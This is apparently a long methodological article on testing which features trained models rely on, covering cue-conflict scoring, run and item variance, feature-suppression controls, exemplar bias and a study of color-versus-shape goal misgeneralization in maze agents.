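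A model can also be stable because it has memorized particular patterns. Qin and colleagues tested this by varying the number of distinct syntax trees in the copied statements. A syntax tree is the grammatical structure of a sentence regardless of its words, so "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. They counted a run as committed to a rule if its final conflict score was above 95% or below 5%.

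| Distinct trees in the copied statements | Conflict score during training | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Familiar sentence structures, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Oscillates | No consistent outcome across runs |
| At least 50 | Stable | The hierarchical rule |

These thresholds apply to training sets with only center-embedded statements. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, the same three patterns appeared as diversity increased, except that the most diverse data led to the linear rule.

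To find out what the memorizing models were doing, Qin and colleagues counted the edits between each conflict sentence's tree and the nearest tree among the copied statements. Models trained on statements with a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that tree or a similar one. On very different trees they scored about 25%, which is chance level in this task and fits random guessing among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". If half the conflict sentences had familiar trees and the model got all of those right, its overall score would be about 62%. The score could stay the same at every checkpoint even if the model never weighed the two rules against each other.

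A rise to the 25% chance level can also be misread. Models trained on 99% right-branching statements consistently scored 0%, which means they followed the linear rule. When Qin and colleagues removed the remaining 1% of center-embedded statements, the score rose to about 25% because the models stopped following either rule, not because they moved toward the hierarchical one.

### Scoring each kind of item separately

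Experimenters should report a separate score for each kind of conflict item they can identify in advance. For tense inflection, Qin and colleagues divided the conflict sentences by whether the misleading noun was in a prepositional phrase ("the keys to the cabinet") or in a center-embedded clause ("the keys that unlock the cabinet"). When only 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most runs scored below chance on the prepositional phrases, which indicates a preference for the linear rule, and around chance on the center-embedded clauses, which indicates no clear preference. A pooled score would suggest a mild preference for the linear rule on both kinds of sentence.

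Pooling can hide an even stronger preference. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects are the same. The training pairs either matched in color, texture and shape or differed in all three, so any one of these features gave the right answer. The conflict pairs matched in only one or two. The table gives the median share of "same" answers over five seeds for two versions of one network design, one trained from scratch and one previously trained to match images with captions.

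| What the two objects share | "Same" answers, trained from scratch | "Same" answers, pretrained on captions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 15% | 1% |
| Texture | 17% | 3% |
| Texture and shape | 16% | 9% |
| Color | 86% | 12% |
| Color and shape | 87% | 41% |
| Color and texture | 96% | 89% |
| Average of the six | 53% | 26% |

The network trained from scratch averages 53%, close to a coin flip, but the separate rows show that it mostly answers by color. The pretrained network's average of 26% also doesn't show that it usually answers "same" when both color and texture match and rarely does when only one matches.

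Comparing different runs' answers to the same items can also help explain an average. Of the networks that Li and colleagues trained, 18 with one layer scored about 55% on the conflict strings. Two networks guessing independently at that rate would agree on only about half the strings (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). These 18 gave nearly identical answers because they all accepted strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the others. Neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule explained these answers. The networks scored about 55% because that share of the conflict strings happened to begin with a closing parenthesis.

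### How far item scores should spread

Scoring different kinds of item separately is only useful if the experimenter knows which kinds to separate. Looking at the spread of scores across individual items doesn't require knowing this. For the red-circle test, the experimenter could make 20 variants of one red square, for example by adding different background specks. The variants have to differ because identical images would normally get identical answers. The item's score is the share of its variants that get the color answer.

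If every variant of every item had an independent 50% chance of getting the color answer, the standard deviation of the item scores would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112,

or about 11 percentage points. If half the items always got the color answer and half never did, it would be 50 points. An observed spread well above 11 points means that the model treats some items differently from others.

Part of any observed spread comes from having only a limited number of variants. With n variants per item, an average score p and an observed standard deviation S, the variance of the items' true probabilities is approximately

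V = [S² − p(1 − p)/n] / (1 − 1/n).

If S is 0.30, p is 0.5 and n is 20, then V is about 0.082, so the standard deviation is about 29 percentage points.

Red squares and blue circles need separate calculations. Pooling them would give an "or" rule a 50-point spread, even though it treats all red squares alike. If the spread is still wide within each group, the model may be relying on memorized images or a third feature, or the items may differ in how clearly they show color and shape. A classifier that weighs color and shape equally will follow color on a vivid red square and shape on a dull one. It will do so consistently if every variant keeps the shade. A wide spread shows that a fixed property of the items affects the answers, but it doesn't rule out mixing.

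De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, made this comparison for language models, though not on a conflict test. They used 118 maintenance rules written by engineers to generate 5,180 multiple-choice questions about which repair fits a given fault, about 44 questions per rule. If a model had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores for the separate rules would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The observed standard deviation averaged 0.222. The evidence for a wide spread is much stronger than the evidence for two peaks. De Silva and colleagues call the distribution sharply two-peaked, but on average only 19% of the rules had scores of at most 10% or at least 90%.

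When variants of the same item tend to get the same answer, the test contains less information than the number of answers suggests. The effective number of independent answers is

N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where N is the total number of answers and ρ, the correlation between answers to variants of one item, equals V/[p(1 − p)]. In the example with S = 0.30, ρ is about 0.33, so 50 items with 20 variants each provide 1,000 answers but only about 140 independent ones. With a similar formula, De Silva and colleagues estimate that their 5,180 questions are worth about 130. That is probably too low. When they treated rules as the unit of analysis, their confidence intervals became 3.2 times as wide, which implies an effective sample of about 500.

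### How many runs, checkpoints and items to use

The number of runs needed depends on how uneven a split the experimenter wants to detect. If a fraction q of all possible runs would follow shape and the rest would follow color, the chance that n runs all follow the same feature is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that follow the less common feature | All of 5 runs agree | All of 10 runs agree | All of 30 runs agree |
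|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for finding a substantial split, and about 30 are needed to find one that affects a tenth of runs. Estimating how often each outcome occurs takes more runs. If 5 of 10 runs follow color, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. If 25 of 50 do, it could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small language models trained to imitate larger ones, reports that its three to six seeds per setting were enough to show that some runs collapse while others succeed, but not enough to show how often.

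A report should give the score of every run, since summaries can hide the runs that matter. Tartaglini and colleagues report medians over five seeds, and a median can stay high even when two runs fail. For one of their best models, one seed in five scored far lower than the others on unfamiliar kinds of images, and for another model two in five did. When there are few runs, a statistical test can't replace the list of scores. On their hardest task, Sahu and Pandey found that about 3 in 10 runs failed in a distinct way, but with ten runs the dip test gave only weak evidence of separate groups (p = 0.07).

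The runs should also differ in more than one respect. Li and colleagues varied starting weights and data order separately and found that the two had similar effects, with differences of more than 90 points in the most extreme cases. Sahu and Pandey found that the sample of training data accounted for 48% of the variance on the hardest task, while the training seed never accounted for more than 10%. Experimenters who can generate new ambiguous data should therefore do so for each run, or at least for some.

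Ten or more evenly spaced checkpoints, starting when accuracy on agreement items levels off, are usually enough to reveal large swings. Total variation depends on the spacing, so it can be compared only between runs with the same spacing. For the item-level check, 50 red squares and 50 blue circles with 20 variants each is a practical choice. If the chance is 50% for all 50 items of one kind, the observed spread will fall between about 9 and 13 points 95% of the time, so a spread of 20 points would be clear evidence that the items differ.

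### When only one trained model exists

Retraining a large model ten times is usually too expensive, and sometimes the experimenter has only the finished model. If the claim is about this particular model, for instance because people are using it, other runs are irrelevant. A middle score from one model can't be an average over runs that disagree, although it may come from a run that was still oscillating. If the claim is about what a training method or network design tends to produce, one model is only one observation. Even if a single run has a color score of 100%, half of all runs trained with the same method could follow shape.

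The item-level checks work on a single model, and saved checkpoints can show whether its behavior had settled. Researchers have already released repeated training runs for some model designs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models resolve ambiguous words, examined nine released seeds of the small model Pythia-14M at 154 checkpoints each. Qin and colleagues mention a public set of 25 versions of the language model BERT. These runs can be used for a conflict test if their training data left the two features ambiguous, or if the experimenter trains each one further on ambiguous data.

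Zhao and colleagues describe an approximation to retraining that takes less compute. They took a pretrained language model with about half a billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further. They repeated this 80 times for each data mix. When 10% of the additional data came from a multiple-choice test, the models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on that test and the other at or above the guessing level of 25%. An experimenter could do the same with an ambiguous training set and then run the conflict test on each copy.

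All the copies start from the same lower layers, so they probably vary less than independently trained models would. If some follow color and others follow shape, the preference depends on chance in the later training. If they all follow color, the reason may be something in the shared layers that another full training run would not reproduce.

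## Testing whether both features affect the decision

Conflict items always contain both features, so they can't show what either feature does alone. The simplest way to find out, which needs no retraining, is to remove or weaken one feature at a time, leave the other intact, and record a separate accuracy for each. For the red-circle classifier, gray circles and squares test shape, and red and blue blurs without an outline test color.

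Park and colleagues follow this plan with their textured objects. Besides the conflict images, they use one set with faint or absent texture and another with a barely visible object, and they report each result separately. They also calculate a shortcut score by adding the error rate on conflict images, the rate of texture answers, and a measure of the mismatch between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. They don't base conclusions on this score because its terms overlap. For example, a texture answer to a conflict image raises both the error rate and the rate of texture answers.

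Suppose the red-circle classifier has a conflict score of 50% and labels 99% of the gray shapes and 99% of the colored blurs correctly. If properties such as position vary at random in these images, then either feature alone is enough for a correct answer. The two 99% scores don't show that both features affect the answer when both are present, because a classifier could follow color whenever there is any and use shape only for gray objects. This fallback rule would also score 99% on both tests, but it would follow color in nearly every conflict, so the conflict score of 50% rules it out. If the conflict score were near 100%, the experimenter would need the log-odds to tell the fallback rule from a weighted sum that favors color.

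A feature can also affect the decision even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy, as we saw with the decision model. To test whether color has such an effect, the experimenter can make the outlines harder to see until accuracy on gray shapes falls to, say, 75%, and then give the same shapes the colors they had in training. If accuracy rises, the classifier is using color.

### Why a ratio cannot replace the two accuracies

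A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% has a shape ratio of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognizes the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same ratio. The first network recognizes neither cue in 90% of the images, while the second always recognizes one of them.

The ratio can also rise while shape recognition gets worse. If a network's shape recognition falls from 30% to 25% and its texture recognition falls from 50% to 15%, the ratio rises from 0.375 to 0.625. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they progressively reduced the numerical precision of image networks' weights. The standard conflict test indicated a growing preference for shape, but on new images they designed to show each cue clearly, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

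The table gives their average accuracies for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks process an image by applying small filters at every position. The last column is the ratio of the two averages.

| Images and permitted answers | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy | Shape ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conflict images, all labels | 4% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Standard conflict images, restricted answers | 20% | 30% | 0.40 |
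| Clearer images, all labels | 46% | 63% | 0.42 |

With all labels permitted, three-quarters of the answers match neither cue. Restricting the answers to the test's 16 categories forces the network to choose one even when it recognizes neither cue. Suppose a network shown a cat with elephant skin assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "rug", 0.02 to "elephant" and 0.01 to "cat". Its unrestricted answer is "rug", but the restricted test records "elephant" and counts it as a texture answer. If the small probabilities for the two cues favor texture on most images, the test will show a strong texture preference in a network that hardly recognizes either cue.

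The lower-ranked labels behind these forced answers still contain real information, especially about shape. If the networks had guessed among the 16 categories whenever they recognized neither cue, each accuracy would have risen by about 5 points. Instead, shape accuracy rose by 16 points and texture accuracy by 9. Kim and colleagues call the restriction a distortion, but it also recovers weak evidence that the top answer leaves out. Its effect on a single network's ratio can also be small, as with AlexNet, an early convolutional network whose ratio rises only from 0.20 to 0.26.

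To keep the weak evidence without restricting the answers, Kim and colleagues score the rank of the correct label:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking for image i. A correct label in first place counts as 1, in third place as 1/3, and in hundredth place as 0.01. By this measure and with the clearer images, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, has a texture preference of 0.49. On the standard conflict test it has a texture preference of 0.77.

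Each of the clearer images shows a single cue, either white contours on black or rearranged patches from inside an object, so they do not test conflict. The shape images come from ten categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the texture images come from ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. Convolutional networks identified 46% of the clear shapes, compared with 4% of the shapes in conflict images, so they can often recognize a shape when it is clear. But their higher accuracy on the clear textures may only mean that a strawberry's surface is easier to identify than an hourglass's outline. Difficulty also varied for people, who identified 99% of the clear shapes and 87% of the clear textures, compared with 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures in the standard conflict images.

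A network may follow one cue only because it can't recognize the other. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 gave the texture answer for 55% of conflict images with familiar shapes and 70% of those with unfamiliar shapes. The network was the same in both cases, so the 15-point increase reflects its inability to recognize the unfamiliar shapes, not a change in how it weighs texture against shape.

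### Suppressing shape, texture and color separately

Burgert and colleagues weakened or removed cues instead of putting them in conflict. They took 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered them in four ways. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of its parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges weakens texture, and converting the image to grayscale removes color. Twenty people classified the same images, each shown for a fifth of a second, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph.

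The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Weakened texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
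| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Networks like the basic ResNet-50 follow texture in conflict tests. On ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. If it classified these photographs mainly by texture, the shuffle should have done little harm, since each piece keeps its surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance.

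The comparison depends on how strongly each method alters the image. With the 3 × 3 shuffle, the same network kept 83%, about as much as with weakened texture, so the evidence that shape matters more comes from the finer grid. In a 224-pixel image, the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them also breaks up any texture with a larger pattern. The scoring rule also matters a little. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they counted the highest-ranked category instead, accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%.

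They also suppressed two features at a time, which comes closer to testing the remaining one alone. ResNet-50 networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only color remained. The order was different for other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on color, so a finding about photographs of animals and vehicles may not hold for other data.

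For comparisons between datasets with different numbers of categories, Burgert and colleagues correct for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

This correction matters most when there are only two answers, because guessing alone would then give 50% accuracy. If the red-circle classifier falls from 99% to 75% when color is missing, it keeps (75 − 50)/(99 − 50), or 51%, of its accuracy above chance. Without the correction, the figure would be 76%.

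Some researchers now report both kinds of test. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), networks trained to imitate a model that works from edge-like images follow shape more often when shape and texture conflict. Citing Burgert and colleagues, the paper calls this a shift in preference and does not claim that reliance on texture fell by the same amount. It also reports a shuffling test and a test on images that contain only shape.

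### When suppression makes images unfamiliar

Cutting a photograph into pieces and shuffling them removes its shapes, but it also adds straight seams that a network may never have seen. The network's errors could come from either change. Blurring an image or removing its color raises the same problem, so the drop in accuracy reflects both how much the network relies on the removed feature and how badly it handles unfamiliar images.

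Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying the seams from a shuffled image onto the original, leaving every piece in its place. If the seams alone caused the errors, this version would be as hard as the shuffled one. The table shows the accuracy each network kept.

| Network and grid | Seams only | Full shuffle | Share of the loss that seams alone produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training, 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% | 42% |
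| ResNet-50, basic training, 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern training, 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% | 14% |

Shuffling always lowered accuracy more than the seams alone did, which supports Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that seams don't explain the whole effect. But the seams explain a large part of it for some networks. With the 8 × 8 grid, the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 kept almost the same accuracy after shuffling, 34% and 35%. The seams alone lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 45 points and ConvNeXtV2's by only 9. Rearranging the pieces then lowered accuracy by a further 21 points for the ResNet-50 and 56 for ConvNeXtV2, so their similar accuracy after shuffling doesn't mean they rely on shape equally. The split between the two effects is approximate because the seams also interrupt some real contours, which removes a little shape.

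The best answer to the objection is a control that adds the artifact without removing the feature. For the red-circle classifier, the experimenter could gray out the background and leave the object colored. If accuracy stays at 99%, gray areas alone don't lower it. It also helps to suppress the same feature in a second way. Burgert and colleagues repeated their comparison between kinds of images, using rotated pieces instead of shuffled ones, a different blur, and scrambled color channels, and found mostly similar results. They acknowledge a problem that neither control solves, which is that some networks were trained on images with patches cut out or swapped, similar to the damage in the test.

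### Comparing equal amounts of damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem, which is that a method that suppresses shape may destroy more useful information than one that suppresses texture. It is not obvious how strong a blur must be to match a given amount of shuffling.

Their solution is to estimate the damage from the images alone. They describe each clean image by a fixed set of pattern measurements and find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculate

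J = S_B / S_W,

where S_B measures how far apart the category averages are and S_W measures how widely images spread within a category. After applying the same calculation to the altered images, they define the Semantic Degradation Index as

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean.

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

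Matching the damage explains little of this reversal. At the settings Jiang and colleagues used before any matching, the five networks kept an average of 68% of their accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Four of the five already lost more from blur, and EfficientNet did so only after matching. The choice of methods is the more likely cause. Grid distortion leaves no seams and keeps neighboring parts together, so it may be much easier for networks to handle than shuffling. Gaussian blur also softens outlines, so some of the accuracy lost under blur is due to lost shape. On Burgert and colleagues' measures of shape preservation, where the original image scores 1, Gaussian blur scores 0.66 and the edge-preserving filter they used scores 0.80.

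The index has its own weaknesses. If grid distortion disturbs the pattern measurements more than it hinders recognition, a distorted image will be easier to recognize than a blurred image with the same SDI, and the comparison will overstate reliance on texture. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the category-separating combinations to the same 800 clean images they used for the baseline. With up to 512 dimensions available, part of the separation on clean images may be overfitting, which almost any alteration would destroy. They say their conclusions depend on the methods, models, images and measurements they chose.

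Kim and colleagues make a different criticism of the suppression approach. They expected some kinds of training, such as on images with misleading textures, to increase shape preference, but Burgert and colleagues' measure often showed no increase. This objection is weak because it assumes that the training had the intended effect.

In these studies, removing either shape or texture lowers convolutional networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, so both affect the decision, even in networks that mostly follow texture when the two conflict. The studies don't reliably show which matters more. Comparing models under the same alteration is safer than comparing alterations. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, five vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly, kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under both blur and distortion, well above the convolutional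 networks.

### Retraining with partial exposure

Removal tests show how a trained model behaves. To study how the learning procedure itself uses two features, Dasgupta and colleagues train new models on other combinations of them.

The experimenter first chooses which feature defines the labels. Suppose it is color, so red objects get label 1 and blue objects get label 0 regardless of shape. The experimenter then trains separate models on three training sets of equal size and gives them all the same test on red squares, which appear in none of the sets.

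| Training condition | Red circles (label 1) | Blue circles (label 0) | Blue squares (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% | None | 50% |
| Zero-shot | 50% | 50% | None |
| Partial exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The cue-conflict condition uses the ambiguous training set from the original test. In the zero-shot condition, every training object is a circle, so only color predicts the label and squares are new at test. The partial-exposure condition adds squares to the zero-shot training set, all of them blue. Accuracy is the share of red squares that the model labels 1, the label that color predicts.

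Dasgupta and colleagues calculate two scores:

feature-level bias = conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias is the learner's preference between the two features. Exemplar bias is how much the learner judges a new object by its overall resemblance to training examples (exemplars) rather than by a rule that uses only the feature it needs. If zero-shot accuracy is 95% and partial-exposure accuracy is 60%, the exemplar bias is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

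The second score can distinguish two learners that both average 50% in the conflict condition. One learner uses a single feature, picked at random from those that fit the training data. In the conflict condition, color and shape both fit, so about half its runs follow color and half follow shape. The other learner gives a new object the label of the training objects it most resembles. A red square matches the red circles in color and the blue squares in shape, so the two labels tie.

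Under partial exposure, the first learner can no longer use shape, because red circles and blue circles have the same shape but different labels. It must use color in every run, so its average is 100%. The blue circles don't help the second learner because they share neither color nor shape with a red square, so the tie remains and its average stays at 50%.

| Learner | Conflict | Zero-shot | Partial exposure | Exemplar bias |
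|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one feature that fits | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Judges by overall similarity | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Guesses on all red squares | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

As the last row shows, an exemplar bias of zero is informative only if zero-shot accuracy is high. The example with 95% and 60% has an exemplar bias of 0.35, which is most of the 0.45 that a pure similarity learner with no preference between the features would have.

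Individual run scores in the conflict condition will often distinguish the first two learners too, unless each run of the similarity learner breaks the tie the same way for every red square.

The 50% prediction for similarity is approximate. A learner that adds up a test item's resemblance to every training example would lean toward label 1, because red circles are twice as common as blue squares. If it chose each label in proportion to these totals, it would score between 50% and 67% under partial exposure.

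If zero-shot accuracy is high, a low partial-exposure score shows that shape affects the decision, even though color alone would fit the partial-exposure training data perfectly. It doesn't prove that the learner compares objects with stored examples, because the rule "answer 1 if the object is red and round" also fits all the training data and labels every red square 0.

### Results for points, text and faces

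Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the retraining test on the points in a plane described earlier, where three models had all scored 50% when the cues conflicted. In this test, the linear model had no exemplar bias, the similarity-based model had a large one, and the small neural network fell in between. Wider neural networks had more exemplar bias than the smallest one. A linear model that could also use the product of the two coordinates had an exemplar bias too, but the bias disappeared when training penalized the model for using more features than it needed.

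In the text experiment, small networks were trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The second feature was the word "film", which appears in about half the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. Conflict accuracy was 19.7%, a feature-level bias of about −0.30, so the networks mostly followed the word instead of the sentiment. Networks trained only on reviews without "film" could still judge reviews that contained it, with a zero-shot accuracy of 84%. Under partial exposure, accuracy fell to 30.1%, for an exemplar bias of 0.54.

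That figure partly reflects the networks' preference for the word. A similarity learner that weighed both features equally would have scored about 50% under partial exposure, so the networks, which scored 30.1%, gave the word more weight than the sentiment. Their score was still higher than the conflict accuracy, so the extra training examples made them use sentiment more.

Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments on photographs of faces deal with this overlap between the two scores. They trained residual networks (ResNets) on six pairs of features, such as "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick". Partial-exposure accuracy was never significantly higher than zero-shot accuracy. Exemplar bias was larger for pairs with a stronger feature-level bias, but the fitted line showed some exemplar bias even for networks with no preference between the two features. Such networks would score near 50% in a conflict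 test, and both features would affect their decisions.

Removing training data can therefore improve a model. In one task, networks learned to tell men from women and were tested on blond men, who were absent from the training data. Their accuracy was 60% when the training data included blond women and 75% when it included no blond people. When the task was to recognize blond hair, leaving non-blond men out of the training data raised accuracy on blond men from 50% to 68%. The extra examples would not have hurt a network that used only the feature it needed.

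Partial exposure also introduces a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, so the networks might just be responding to that correlation. To check this, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation but different proportions of the four combinations. Accuracy with these sets was much closer to the zero-shot level, which shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine the result. But the new sets also included some examples of the combination used at test. In the experiment with faces, these made up a quarter of the examples with one label. The improvement may therefore come largely from seeing the test combination in training, and the control provides little evidence about how a learner treats an entirely new combination.

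Exemplar bias can also depend on where a model gets its information. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to transformers, the network design behind most language models. When the transformers learned the examples in training, and so stored the information in their weights, they followed the rule completely. They classified new cases entirely by similarity when the same kind of examples appeared only in the input at test time, but pretraining on sequences that required a rule removed this reliance on similarity. A language model may therefore mix both features when the ambiguous examples are in its prompt, even if it would follow a single rule after being trained on them.

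## Looking for a third feature

A third feature, such as position in the picture, can produce any conflict score. Suppose again that the training images have red circles on the left and blue squares on the right. The color score of a classifier that uses only position then depends on where the experimenter places the shape in each conflict item. If position supports the color answer on a share m of these items, the color score is m. Random placement makes m about 0.5, so the classifier appears to favor neither color nor shape. If m is 0.9, the classifier appears to strongly favor color, although color has no effect on its answers.

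A third feature can also reverse a real preference. The classifier described earlier gives color three times as much weight as shape, but it gives position more weight than either. Its color score ranges from 7% to nearly 100%, depending only on placement.

This can easily happen when the experimenter makes conflict items by editing training images. A blue square recolored red is still on the right, so everything except its color still goes with label 0. A classifier that uses only position will answer 0, which counts as a shape answer. It will also give the shape answer for recolored circles, so its color score will be 0%. If the experimenter changes the shapes instead of the colors, the same classifier will score 100% for color.

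It helps to make half the conflict items by editing color and half by editing the other cue, then score the halves separately. A classifier that follows color will pick the class color indicates on 100% of items in both halves, while one that follows an unedited third feature will do so on 0% of the first half and 100% of the second.

### Yellow gems and red lines

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces an apparent preference for color to a feature that nobody had set out to test. Earlier experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agents reliably went to the gem. The gem has the training goal's color and the red line has its shape, so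 this looks like a test of color against shape.

To train many agents quickly, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze. It is always 5 × 5 squares, while the original mazes were up to 25 × 25, and it has no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. Each main experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

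Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, so they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they count a score of 80% as full preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share q of the mazes, it should reach the gem first in 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, of them. A score of 65% then means the agent headed for the gem in 75% of the mazes. This conversion is rough because the baseline comes from one agent.

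They also recorded how many steps the agents took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and one moving at random needs about 96. Step counts serve the same purpose as agreement items, because they distinguish a capable agent with no preference from one that can't detect either object. Both may score 50%, but the second will take far more steps.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiments. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. When the line was blue, some agents became worse at reaching either object. A general preference for color over shape doesn't explain these differences, since none of the three lines is yellow.

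Their proposed explanation starts from the image format. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent could find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. The training mazes were therefore ambiguous between two features that a person would call "yellow". The table shows which objects each kind of agent could detect on a plain black background.

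| Test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line against yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line against yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Red line against green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

The original mazes' textured backgrounds were not equally bright in the three channels, which could favor one channel over another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines against the gem became much more alike. This supports their suspicion that the textures had caused the difference.

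Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested the red line against the green line. The two lines have the same shape and neither is yellow, so a preference for yellow or for lines would not favor either one. Some agents preferred red and roughly as many preferred green. Many others had no strong preference, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred red also reached objects less efficiently, perhaps because of the colors of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

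If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because it doesn't detect red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a linear regression across the 100 agents and found an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75). Results from a test in which both objects have the same shape therefore predict more than half of the variation in results from an apparent test of color against shape.

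### What the color channels leave unexplained

The other 44% of the variation is too large to be sampling error. With 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 percentage points. If the agents' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling error accounts for only about 1% of the variance. Some of the rest may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found agents that don't fit the explanation at all. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as color.

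The explanation is also incomplete, because an agent that uses only the green channel detects both the green line and the yellow gem and so has no reason to choose the line. Many agents did choose it, so something else must have determined their choice, perhaps the line's shape or the number of bright pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but about half chose the gem, and they say they can't explain why. One possible reason is that green repels some of the agents. In tests of a red line against a green or blue one, scores for red rose above 80%, which is more than an agent would get by just ignoring the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. Since yellow contains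 green, the same agents might avoid a yellow line.

To look for rare behavior, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. One highly capable agent showed no color preference in any test. Another performed worse than random movement when both objects were single-channel lines. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 behaves this way, an experiment with 100 runs has an 82% chance of including no such run.

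With this many measurements, some unusual results will be due to chance. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss this as a statistical artifact because all the scores were between 45% and 50%.

### Checking what reaches the model

The original maze experiment had a simpler problem. The agents often couldn't detect the objects, because the software shrank each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the network. In a sample of 100 mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the shrinking made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

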